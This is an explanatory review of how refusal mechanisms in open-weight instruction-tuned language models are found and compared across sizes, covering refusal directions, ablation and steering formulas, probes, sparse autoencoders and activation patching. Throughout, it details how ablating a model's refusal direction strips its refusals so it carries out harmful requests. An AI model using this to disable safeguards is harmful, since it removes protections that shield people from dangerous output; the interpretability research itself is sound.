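# How refusal mechanisms differ between small and mid-sized instruction-tuned language models

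## What is a refusal mechanism, and how is it found inside a model?

An instruction-tuned language model is a text-generating neural network trained first on a very large body of text and then to follow instructions and, in most cases, to decline harmful ones. It typically answers a request for a soup recipe with a recipe and a request for a way to make sarin with a short apology. Its refusal mechanism is the part of its internal computation that causes this difference. Researchers study the mechanism in open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they need access to the numbers inside a model while it runs. They have mostly studied models with one to nine billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and their findings may not hold for a model ten times as large or one from another developer.

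### The parts of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token position, often several thousand numbers long. This running vector is the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and every layer adds to the residual stream twice. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step for the vector x at position i as follows, here without the layer indices:

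x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention term sums the outputs of several attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head compares a query from the current position with keys from that position and all earlier ones, then adds up the values at those positions, weighted by how well each key matches the query. In many recent models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which is called grouped-query attention. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each position separately. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) surveys work suggesting that these blocks store factual associations. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

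Since everything enters the residual stream by addition, a researcher can split the final vector into the contributions of individual components. They can also change the vector at an intermediate layer and let the later layers run on the altered version. Even modest models have many components: Gemma-2-2B has 208 attention heads, Phi-4-mini has 768 and Qwen3-8B has 1,152. Heads are usually labelled by their layer and their number within it, so L17.H17 means head 17 of layer 17.

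A chat template surrounds each request with fixed marker tokens before it reaches the model. Most studies of refusal take their measurements at the markers that follow the request, where the model has processed the whole request but has not yet written anything.

Pretraining alone gives a model little tendency to refuse. Developers teach it to refuse through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate sample answers that include refusals. They often follow this with preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, measured the effect on Llama-3.1-8B. The base model refused 21% of harmful prompts, a version with supervised fine-tuning refused 99%, and the finished instruction-tuned model refused 98%.

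Two instruction-tuned models of the same size can differ widely in what they refuse, depending on how they were trained. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the same base models to refuse using three different methods. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of malicious prompts that drew an unsafe answer fell from 65.5% to 34.3% with supervised fine-tuning and to 1.2% with a form of preference optimisation. Refusals of harmless prompts that look dangerous rose from 6.0% to 59.6% with supervised fine-tuning and to 34.4% with preference optimisation.

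### From recognising harm to writing a refusal

To refuse a request, a model has to represent it as harmful, some components have to turn that representation into a decision, and later layers have to produce the wording. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) calls these steps detection, routing and output. A companion study on politically sensitive topics in Chinese gives a good reason to treat detection and routing separately. A simple classifier could recover a prompt's sensitivity from the activations of four models with 93.8 to 99.0% accuracy, yet Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of cases, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88%. Both models' activations contained the information, but training had attached different behaviour to it.

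In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a similar separation between harmfulness and refusal for harmful requests. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) describes states in which a model recognises harm but does not refuse.

The decision to refuse seems to depend on different inputs in different model families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares four models. Refusal tracks harm specifically in two, tracks moral content more broadly in a third, and is indeterminate in the fourth. This split is provisional because the evidence is causal for only one of the two harm-tracking models and correlational for the other.

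Later layers set the wording of a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing one refusal-related component of the activations at layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B-it shifted the output from first-person refusals ("I cannot provide instructions") to third-person warnings about a dangerous request. A researcher who counts only apologies would score that as a loss of refusal, although the model may still be declining to help. Frank's measurements on Qwen3-8B are consistent with a decision to refuse that comes before the wording, since the layer-by-layer profile of the push towards refusal was nearly the same at the last token of the prompt as at the first generated token. The three stages overlap in practice, and no specific layer separates them.

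### The refusal direction

The most common tool for studying refusal is a single direction in the residual stream. To find it, Arditi and colleagues ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

Here μ is the mean activation at one layer and one token position, ‖r‖ is the length of r, and r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate direction, so a model with 26 layers and five usable positions has 130 candidates. Researchers then use a small validation set to pick the candidate that changes refusal most and other behaviour least. The best layer and position vary between models. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) obtained their best vectors from layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 in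 Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 in Qwen 3 8B, each at a different token position. A model's refusal direction is therefore the result of a search, and a different selection rule can give a different vector.

Two interventions test whether the direction matters. Ablation deletes whatever part of an activation lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Addition, also called steering, pushes an activation along it:

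x′ = x + αr

In a toy model whose activations have two coordinates, harmful prompts might average (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), which has length 2, so the normalised direction is (1, 0). A prompt with activation (2.5, 0.7) has a projection of 2.5 on this direction, and ablating the direction leaves (0, 0.7). The second coordinate, which might represent the topic of the request, is unchanged. Adding the unnormalised difference to the harmless average gives (1, 1) + (2, 0) = (3, 1), the harmful average.

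Ablation is not the opposite of this, because it moves both averages to (0, 1), where neither class normally lies. It removes the distinction between the classes without making a harmful prompt look like a harmless one. If a model behaves strangely afterwards, the unusual activation may be the cause.

Arditi and colleagues ablate the direction at every layer and position but add it at only one layer, across all positions. If ablation lowers refusal on harmful prompts, the model's normal refusals depended on the direction. If addition produces refusals of harmless prompts, the direction is enough to trigger refusal in a model that otherwise works as usual. Neither result shows which components wrote the direction into the residual stream.

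Researchers must also choose how far to push, which is delicate when models differ in size because the typical length of their activations differs too. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) express the push as a fraction of the target model's median activation length and look for the smallest of five strengths at which the model refuses half of a set of harmless prompts. Gemma-2-27B reached that point at a strength of 0.1 and Llama-3.1-8B at 0.8. They also set the layer by relative depth, its position as a fraction of the model's total layers. For example, a relative depth of 0.5 is layer 13 of 26 or layer 40 of 80.

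### Probes and features

Some methods only read activations. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label, such as harmful or harmless, from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. If it succeeds on prompts outside its training set, the information is present in a simple form at the layer the activations came from.

A probe's accuracy can easily mislead researchers. Frank's probes for political sensitivity could reach 100% accuracy, but so could probes trained on shuffled labels, because almost any small set of examples can be separated when the vectors are long enough. The two differed only when each probe had to classify a category of prompts absent from its training data. The real probes then kept 91 to 100% accuracy, while the shuffled-label probes dropped to chance. Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present, not that later layers use it, a limit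 that Naseem also stresses. Researchers have to intervene in the model to show that it uses the information.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few items from a long list of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dⱼ is a feature direction, each fⱼ measures how strongly that feature is active, b is a constant, and almost all the fⱼ are zero for any given token. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as a topic or a kind of request, which allows finer distinctions than one averaged direction does. In the work on Gemma-2-9B-it, holding one subset of features at a fixed value on ordinary prompts produced language about content safety, while doing the same with another subset produced deflections in which the model talked about itself.

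Clamping a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is an intervention, so it supports a causal claim in a way that observing which features are active does not. Because an SAE reconstructs the activation only approximately, its features may miss part of the mechanism. The features are also specific to the model and layer the SAE was trained on, so feature 500 in a small model has no built-in counterpart in a larger one.

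### Finding the responsible components

To trace refusal to specific attention heads and MLP blocks, rather than to directions, researchers use activation patching, also called activation interchange. They run the model on a harmful prompt and a harmless prompt of matching form, and store one component's activations. They then rerun one prompt, replacing that component's activations with those from the other prompt. Any change in the output is due to this replacement.

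Frank turns this into two numbers. The model first writes a short continuation to the harmless prompt. The score ℓ is the negative log-likelihood of that fixed text, which is higher the less probable the model makes it. A harmful prompt makes the helpful continuation less probable, which opens a gap:

gap = ℓ(harmful) − ℓ(harmless)

necessity = [ℓ(harmful) − ℓ(harmful, with the head's harmless activation)] / gap

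sufficiency = [ℓ(harmless, with the head's harmful activation) − ℓ(harmless)] / gap

Suppose ℓ is 3.0 on the harmful prompt and 1.0 on the harmless one, so the gap is 2.0. If swapping one head's harmless activation into the harmful run lowers ℓ from 3.0 to 2.9, the head's necessity is 0.1/2.0, or 5%. If swapping its harmful activation into the harmless run raises ℓ from 1.0 to 1.02, its sufficiency is 0.02/2.0, or 1%. (Frank averages over many pairs before dividing.) Real values are of this order, with necessity ranging from 1.1 to 8.5% among the leading heads of the three models Frank studied most closely. Necessity and sufficiency are therefore matters of degree here, not all-or-nothing as in logic.

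A head that shows both necessity and sufficiency is a candidate gate, an earlier head that helps start the refusal computation. Later heads that show necessity but little sufficiency are candidate amplifiers, which strengthen the signal. To check that these later heads depend on the gate, Frank uses a knockout test, which sets the gate's output to zero and measures whether they contribute less.

Interchange can miss heads that do the same job, because swapping one may change nothing while the other still does it. A set of components that reproduces the whole effect may also include some that aren't needed, so *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) claims only that its sets are sufficient, not that they are minimal. The method also takes a lot of compute. In Qwen3-8B, Frank ran it only on the ten heads, out of 1,152, that an earlier screen had ranked highest.

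Computing time is an even bigger obstacle to finding the whole circuit, the set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Cheng and colleagues counted 8,790 possible connections in Gemma 2 2B and 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B, counting only from the steered layer upwards. They therefore estimate the effect of each swap from gradients, an approximation called attribution patching. To test whether the resulting circuit is faithful, they steer the model, reset everything outside the circuit to its unsteered value, and compute the fraction of the steering effect that remains. They count a circuit as faithful when this fraction reaches 0.85.

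Direct logit attribution takes far less computation but gives weaker evidence. It takes the vector that a component adds to the residual stream and measures how much that vector directly raises the logits of refusal words relative to the first word of a normal answer. This finds components that affect the output directly but misses those that act through other components. In Qwen3-8B, the head with the strongest gate-like signature among the ten tested ranked only 292nd by direct logit attribution. The ranking also depends on which words are compared. When Frank replaced the prompt-specific answer word with a fixed "The", the overall order of heads hardly changed, but three of the top five did. Direct logit attribution can therefore identify candidate components, but a causal claim also requires interchange or knockout.

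### Deciding what counts as a refusal

All these methods need a way to tell whether a reply is a refusal, and they usually use phrase matching. A script counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a string such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This is quick and repeatable, but a compliant reply that contains one of these phrases counts as a refusal, while a polite evasion or gibberish without one counts as compliance. Armstrong and colleagues found that ablating Gemma-2-27B's own direction removed its refusals but made every response repetitive. Phrase matching alone would have counted this as a success, but they excluded the model from their ablation results.

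A judge model is a second language model that classifies the reply. Llama Guard, the judge model that recurs in this literature, classifies replies as safe or unsafe. A safe reply is not necessarily a refusal, since a model can give a harmless but useless answer to a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues therefore report both a refusal score and a safety score. Nguyen and colleagues use Llama Guard on malicious prompts and phrase matching on harmless ones.

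Both can be checked against human labels, but few studies have them. Frank had two annotators label 120 replies without knowing the experimental condition, and they agreed on 107. Compared with the final labels, the automatic scoring had counted too few refusals. Correcting it raised the estimated refusal rate from 4.7 to 7.9% for Qwen3-8B on political prompts, and from 57.9 to 69.7% for Phi-4-mini on safety prompts. Errors of about three percentage points in one model and twelve in another are large enough to create an apparent difference between them, though here the prompts also differed.

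### Sizes, families and four kinds of likeness

Here, small models have about 1 to 4 billion parameters, mid-sized ones 7 to 32 billion, and large ones 70 billion or more, though many authors call an 8-billion model small. A few models fall between these bands, such as the 6- and 34-billion versions of Yi Chat in the study by Arditi and colleagues. Comparisons across sizes are cleanest within one family, because the developer, the architecture and much of the training stay roughly the same. Four families offer instruction-tuned models in more than one band.

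| Family | Small | Mid-sized | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (Google) | Gemma-2-2B, 26 layers | Gemma-2-9B, 42 layers; Gemma-2-27B, 46 layers | none |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 28 layers | Qwen2.5-7B, 28 layers | Qwen2.5-72B, 80 layers |
| Llama (Meta) | Llama-3.2-1B, 16 layers | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | Llama-3.1-70B, 80 layers |
| Phi (Microsoft) | Phi-4-mini, 32 layers | Phi-4 (14B), 40 layers | none |

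Parameter count and depth do not rise together. The two smaller Qwen2.5 models both have 28 layers, although one has more than four times as many parameters as the other, and Gemma-2-27B is barely deeper than Gemma-2-9B. Most of the extra parameters went into width (longer residual vectors and bigger blocks).

When researchers say that two models have the same refusal mechanism, they can mean several things. They may mean that the models have similar representations, in that activations separate harmful from harmless requests in both. A probe with proper controls can establish this. They may mean that the refusal direction has a similar effect, so that ablating it lowers refusal and adding it raises refusal in each model. Showing this requires an intervention and a sound way of scoring replies. They may also mean that the components are arranged similarly, with a gate at an intermediate depth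 and amplifiers after it, which requires interchange and knockout experiments in both models to show.

The strongest claim is that individual heads correspond across models. Labels can't establish this, because the heads within a layer could be reordered without changing the model's output, so L13.H7 in one model has no special relation to L13.H7 in another. Head counts also differ, and a model with 208 heads cannot match one with 1,152 one to one. Researchers therefore have to pair heads across sizes by what the heads do. Frank found the same order of gate and later heads in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, but at different locations in each, and does not claim that the individual heads correspond.

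## Do models of every size have a refusal direction?

Researchers have found a refusal direction in nearly all the instruction-tuned models they have tested, which range from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Ablating this direction lowers refusal, and adding it raises refusal. Models can have such a direction even when their heads do not correspond. Models differ in where the direction works and how strong the intervention must be, but these differences are only loosely related to size.

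A direction counts as a refusal direction only if manipulating it changes whether the model refuses. Any two sets of prompts have slightly different average activations, so subtracting one average from the other gives a vector in every model, even one that never refuses.

### Thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues made the original claim of a refusal direction for 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The developers of Qwen Chat and Yi Chat aligned their models by fine-tuning, while those of Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 used preference optimisation.

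Testing every candidate direction by generating full replies would take a lot of computation, so the team used a shortcut. Each model tends to open its refusals with the same one or two tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If P is the total probability that the model gives to those opening tokens, the log-odds of refusal are

log-odds = ln(P / (1 − P))

A value of 0 means an even chance of refusal, 4.6 means 99% and −4.6 means 1%.

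For each candidate, they computed the average log-odds on 32 harmful prompts while ablating it and on 32 harmless prompts while adding it. They rejected a candidate if adding it did not raise the average above 0. They also rejected it if ablating it produced a KL divergence of 0.1 or more on harmless prompts. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, in this case the model's next-token probabilities with and without the ablation.

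They also excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers. A direction that close to the output might just represent the word "I", and removing it would stop the model from writing that word without changing the decision to refuse. From the remaining candidates, they chose the one with the lowest log-odds of refusal under ablation.

The table gives the results by family and size. Before any intervention, all harmful prompts had log-odds of at least 0 and all harmless prompts had log-odds of at most 0, because the team had filtered out the rest.

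| Model | Layer chosen | Relative depth | Harmful prompts, direction ablated | Harmless prompts, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 0.63 | −4.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 0.53 | −5.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 0.58 | −5.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 0.78 | −4.2 | 1.9 |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | −6.7 | 2.0 |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 0.62 | −11.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 0.56 | −14.4 | 6.7 |
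| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 0.50 | −12.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14 of 32 | 0.44 | −5.3 | 5.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26 of 40 | 0.65 | −4.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 21 of 80 | 0.26 | −4.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | −9.7 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 25 of 80 | 0.31 | −7.8 | 0.1 |

Ablating the refusal direction suppressed refusal in all 13 models. The effect was weakest in Qwen 72B, where the log-odds of refusal after ablation were −4.2, a probability of about 1.4%. In four of the five families, the largest model kept slightly higher log-odds than the smallest, but the values are so low that this difference would rarely change whether a model refuses. In full replies to 100 new harmful and 100 new harmless instructions, ablation also lowered refusal, and adding the direction raised it.

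The results for addition vary more. Llama 3 70B barely passed, with log-odds that correspond to a 53% chance of refusal, compared with more than 99.9% for Llama 3 8B. The selection rule is a more likely cause than a failure of steering in a large model. The rule selects for the strongest ablation and requires only that the addition score be above 0, so it may have passed over a layer where addition works much better. In the rest of the table, how a model learned to refuse predicts its addition score better than its size does. All six Qwen and Yi models score between 1.1 and 2.0, while the Gemma and Llama models, apart from Llama 3 70B, score between 2.8 and 7.7.

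Removing the direction did little harm to the models' other abilities at any size. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it lowered Qwen 72B's score from 77.2% to 76.5% and Qwen 1.8B's from 43.1% to 43.0%. The largest exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on school mathematics problems.

But scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell in all 13 models, and larger models lost less in every family. Qwen lost 4.6 points at 1.8 billion parameters and 1.4 at 72 billion, while Llama 2 lost 3.7 points at 7 billion and 1.0 at 70 billion. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the questions are close to topics that models refuse. The smaller losses might mean that the direction is more specific to refusal in larger models, or only that larger models answer such questions well enough that their answers are hard to disrupt.

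The system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's request, can change how much of a model's refusal depends on the direction. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction and used a classifier to count how many of 159 harmful requests the models carried out. Without a system prompt, Llama 2 carried out 79.9% at 7 billion parameters, 61.0% at 13 billion and 62.9% at 70 billion. With Meta's default prompt, which instructs the model to be safe, the figures were 22.6%, 6.9% and 4.4%.

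Llama 2 therefore kept most of its refusals after losing the direction when the prompt asked for safe behaviour, and the larger models kept more. By contrast, Qwen's 7-, 14- and 72-billion-parameter models carried out between 75% and 84% of the requests with or without their own system prompt, and the two smaller ones stayed in that range even with Meta's system prompt.

### Eleven newer models

Armstrong and colleagues tested 11 newer models in November 2026. They mainly wanted to transfer directions between models, but first had to establish what each model's own direction does. They took the direction at the last prompt token, halfway through each model, without searching for the best layer. They then added it at five strengths (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 times the median activation length) and defined the working strength as the lowest at which the model refuses at least half of 64 harmless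 prompts.

The table also gives the highest refusal rate across the five strengths at each of three relative depths. These depth figures come from a separate run, so they can differ from the main results by a few points. All refusal rates are percentages.

| Model | Refusal of harmful prompts, no steering | Working strength | Refusal of harmless prompts at that strength | Highest at depth 0.25 | Highest at depth 0.5 | Highest at depth 0.75 |
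|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73 | 0.4 | 53 | 2 | 50 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 | 0.8 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89 | 0.8 | 71 | 38 | 88 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91 | 0.2 | 77 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89 | 0.4 | 57 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64 | 0.8 (depth 0.75) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94 | 0.4 | 100 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95 | 0.4 | 94 | 56 | 100 | 98 |
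| Gemma-2-27B | 89 | 0.1 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 63 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 94 | 0.4 | 92 | 58 | 94 | 97 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 0.8 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 6 |

Ten of the 11 models refused at least half of the harmless prompts when steered at some depth and strength. A model that refuses 50% at its working strength isn't necessarily harder to steer than one that refuses 100%, because the steps between strengths are large and one model may just reach the threshold while another exceeds it by a wide margin. Gemma-2-27B, for example, refused 50% at a strength of 0.1 but 100% at higher strengths. Llama-3.2-1B had the weakest response of the ten, since no strength took it much beyond 50%.

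Mistral-7B is the exception. It refused only 9% of harmful prompts without steering, and adding its own refusal direction never made it refuse more than 20% of harmless ones. The same procedure worked well in both smaller and larger models, so size can't explain the result. Its low baseline refusal rate is the more obvious reason, because a direction can trigger little refusal in a model that has hardly learned to refuse. The direction seems sound, since it causes refusals when Armstrong and colleagues transfer it to other models. This suggests that Mistral-7B represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests but only weakly links that difference to refusal.

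### The layer at which the direction works

Armstrong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B's own direction produced no refusals at relative depths of 0.25 and 0.5, at any of the five strengths. At 0.75, it made the model refuse every harmless prompt. They therefore ran all their refusal experiments on this model at 0.75, and did not change the depth for any other model. If they had tested only the middle of the model, Qwen2.5-72B would have looked like a second exception.

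Earlier results from the original Qwen models, an older generation, make an accident less likely. In the 72B model, Arditi and colleagues' search chose layer 62 of 80, a relative depth of 0.78 and almost as late as their rules allowed. In the three smaller models, it chose relative depths from 0.53 to 0.63. In both generations, the direction that worked in the 72B model came from later than halfway. A researcher who applied a small Qwen model's mid-depth setting to the largest model would have wrongly concluded that the largest model has no refusal direction.

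Other families do not share this shift. In Gemma 2, the direction at a depth of 0.25 produced at most 5% refusal at 2 billion parameters, 56% at 9 billion and 100% at 27 billion, so earlier layers became more effective with size. In Llama 3, the middle depth worked best or joint best at all three sizes. In Llama 2, the relative depth of the chosen layer rose from 0.44 to 0.65 and then fell to 0.26 as model size increased. Three depths per model is a coarse sample, and Armstrong and colleagues rounded the weights of their two largest models to 4 bits to save memory, which might affect the details. Even so, no single relative depth suits every size.

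Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) had a similar experience with ten open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B, in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*. They chose a layer for each model by inspecting the steered replies, and found that a poor choice either had no effect or made the model produce nonsense. The best layers were near the middle of the model.

### How much refusal ablation removes

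Armstrong and colleagues also ablated the single direction they had found at each model's steering depth and measured how many of 64 harmful prompts the model still refused. Refusal fell in every model that normally refuses, but remained substantial in several. Excluding Gemma-2-27B, whose replies became repetitive, the average refusal rate fell from 86% to 19%.

The remaining refusal differed mainly by family. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B refused nothing afterwards. Llama kept much of its refusal at every size, with 36% remaining at 1 billion parameters, 50% at 8 billion and 34% at 70 billion. Only Qwen2.5's remaining refusal rose steadily with size, from 5% to 8% and then 23%. Its 72-billion-parameter model also had the lowest baseline of the three.

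The remaining refusals do not necessarily mean that refusal in Llama has some other basis, because the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts can rotate from one layer to the next. A direction found halfway through the model may therefore fit other layers badly. To test this, Armstrong and colleagues computed a separate direction for each layer's output and removed it at that layer.

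Refusal then fell to 0% in all the mid-sized and large models they could test (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B). Among the small models, refusal was still 14% in Llama-3.2-1B, 6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 48% in Phi-3-mini, four times its rate with the single direction. Removing one direction per layer is a stronger intervention than removing the same one throughout, so these results don't fully support the original claim of a single direction. They also don't address whether one layer can hold several refusal directions. But they do show that larger models are no harder to affect in this way.

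Arditi and colleagues got stronger results from a single direction, probably because they searched for the best one. In both Llama 3 models, the direction they selected came from the fifth-from-last prompt token. Armstrong and colleagues always used the last token, and using a fixed token and depth may work poorly for Llama.

The repetitive replies of Gemma-2-27B are a more serious problem. Llama Guard still classed 91% of them as unsafe, so a judge model would have missed the failure, as would phrase matching. Armstrong and colleagues caught it with a simple check for replies with fewer than three words or less than 30% distinct words. They added the exclusion rule after the main run, which calls for some caution, but they report reaching the same conclusions about transfer with the model included.

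Marshall and colleagues offer a possible explanation for such failures. Ablation sets the component along the refusal direction to zero, which assumes that zero is where a model's activations lie when it has no tendency to refuse. In many models they lie elsewhere. Their method instead moves the component to its average value on harmless prompts, and then adds a chosen multiple of the direction:

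x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂ + (r̂ · μ(harmless)) r̂ + αr

In the toy model, the average is (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Plain ablation moves both averages to (0, 1). The corrected version moves both to (1, 1), the normal harmless value, when α = 0, and to (3, 1) when α = 1.

The correction mattered most in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network. Plain ablation made it write strings of digits and word fragments, while the corrected method produced coherent text. Gemma-2-27B, a transformer, may have the same problem, but nobody in these studies tried the correction on it. Its refusals do depend on a direction that researchers can remove cleanly. When Armstrong and colleagues used directions carried over from other models, one per layer, the model refused only 1% of harmful prompts and its replies almost never became repetitive. The fault therefore seems to lie in the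 vector computed from Gemma-2-27B's own activations.

### Does steering weaken with size?

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, report that it does. They studied Llama 2 Chat at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters using questions with two possible answers. In a typical question, a user asks for help stealing money, answer A declines, and answer B starts to give tips.

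They ran each model on both answers, subtracted the last-token activation for the compliant answer from the one for the refusal, and averaged these differences over many questions. This gave one vector per layer. They then added or subtracted each vector at its own layer, across all token positions, and measured how much the probability of the refusing answer changed on new questions. The peak change y over all layers fell with the parameter count x, in billions, according to this fitted curve:

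y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

The curve gives about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion one and 0.08 for the 70-billion one, so nearly all of the decline happens between the two smaller models. The curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only three sizes, so its good match is not evidence that the decline is exponential or that it continues in other models.

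Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows the layer where it enters. This explanation does not fit the results well, because the amount of later computation grows most between the two larger models, where the effect hardly changes. Llama 2 has 32 layers at 7 billion parameters, 40 at 13 billion and 80 at 70 billion. They also found that pushing away from refusal had a larger effect than pushing towards it at every size, which they attribute to safety training having already moved the models close to maximum refusal.

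Their test is also narrow because the model chooses between two printed answers instead of writing a reply, and a vector built from answer choices may differ from one built from harmful and harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues tested the same three Llama 2 models on open-ended prompts. With the direction added, the log-odds of refusing harmless prompts were 5.9, 2.8 and 5.2 from the smallest model to the largest, or refusal probabilities of about 99.7%, 94% and 99.4%. Steering was therefore weakest at 13 billion parameters and almost as strong at 70 billion as in the smallest model.

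The working strengths from Armstrong and colleagues also give a mixed picture.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 7B, 72B) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 (1B, 8B, 70B) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 seem to become harder to steer with size, while Gemma 2 becomes easier. The increases are less certain than they appear, because the 0.8 for Qwen2.5-72B comes from a later layer than the other two Qwen values. Only the 0.2 and 0.4 are directly comparable.

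Armstrong and colleagues tried only five strengths, so each entry also stands for a range. An entry of 0.4 means the threshold is above 0.2 and at most 0.4, and an entry of 0.8 means it is above 0.4 and at most 0.8. Two models listed at 0.4 and 0.8 could therefore have nearly equal thresholds, such as 0.39 and 0.41. These ranges can't explain the drop in Gemma 2, because Gemma-2-9B needs a strength above 0.2 and Gemma-2-27B needs at most 0.1, which is less than half as much. The clearest size difference in these data is therefore the opposite of what we would expect if steering weakened with size.

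Results like these also depend on the unit in which researchers measure a push. Suppose a smaller model's activations have a typical length of 50, and its harmful and harmless averages lie 10 apart. In a larger model, the typical length is 200 and the averages lie 20 apart. If each model starts to refuse harmless prompts once the push is as long as the distance between its averages, the larger model needs a push that is twice as long in absolute terms but half as long relative to its typical activation length.

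The apparent effect of model size on steering then depends on how researchers measure the push. A fixed push of length 10 is enough for the smaller model but not for the larger one, so steering appears to weaken with size. As a fraction of activation length, the smaller model needs a push of 10/50, or 0.2, and the larger needs 20/200, or 0.1, so steering appears to get easier. In multiples of the distance between the averages, both models need exactly 1, so size appears to make no difference.

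Measuring an added vector's length relative to the activation's length makes sense because a transformer rescales the residual stream before each block, so later layers respond to the vector's relative length rather than its absolute length. But this measure ignores how far apart a model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts normally are. Arditi and colleagues use that distance directly by adding the unscaled difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt.

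Ali and colleagues do something similar, but they scale their averaged vector up to the average length of the individual differences. These differences partly cancel when averaged, so the amount of scaling depends on how consistent they are, which may vary with model size.

The two designs also differ in what they hold fixed. Ali and colleagues fix the size of the push in these units and measure how much behaviour changes, while Armstrong and colleagues fix a target behaviour and search for the push that reaches it. Results from the first design depend on where the chosen strength falls on each model's response curve. Averaged over the ten models that respond, refusal of harmless prompts in Armstrong and colleagues' data was 9% at a strength of 0.1, 27% at 0.2, 66% at 0.4 and 88% at 0.8, then fell to 74% at 1.2 as replies began to break down. A single strength can be too weak for one model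 and past the peak for another, and the comparison would then show a difference in steerability that testing a full range of strengths might remove.

### Reading refusal from intermediate layers

Linear probes only read activations, so they don't require choosing a strength. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on the last prompt token at every layer of three models. They used 4,982 prompts that a model should refuse and 5,000 that it should answer. To stop the probes from relying on style, they had a language model write new harmful requests in the style of harmless ones, and vice versa. They also kept very similar prompts together when splitting the data into training and test sets.

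| Model | Layers | Accuracy after layer 1 | First layer with at least 95% | First layer with at least 99% | Best accuracy in first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 88.9% | 4 | 10 | 99.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 36 | 89.0% | 8 | 17 | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 88.2% | 6 | 21 | 99.5% |

The information is available well before the last layer in all three models. The probes reach 99% accuracy about a third of the way through the 3- and 27-billion-parameter models and just under halfway through the 4-billion-parameter one. The gap in best accuracy, 99.3% versus 99.5%, is roughly three of the 1,500 or so test prompts, so it gives no reason to think that larger models separate the classes better.

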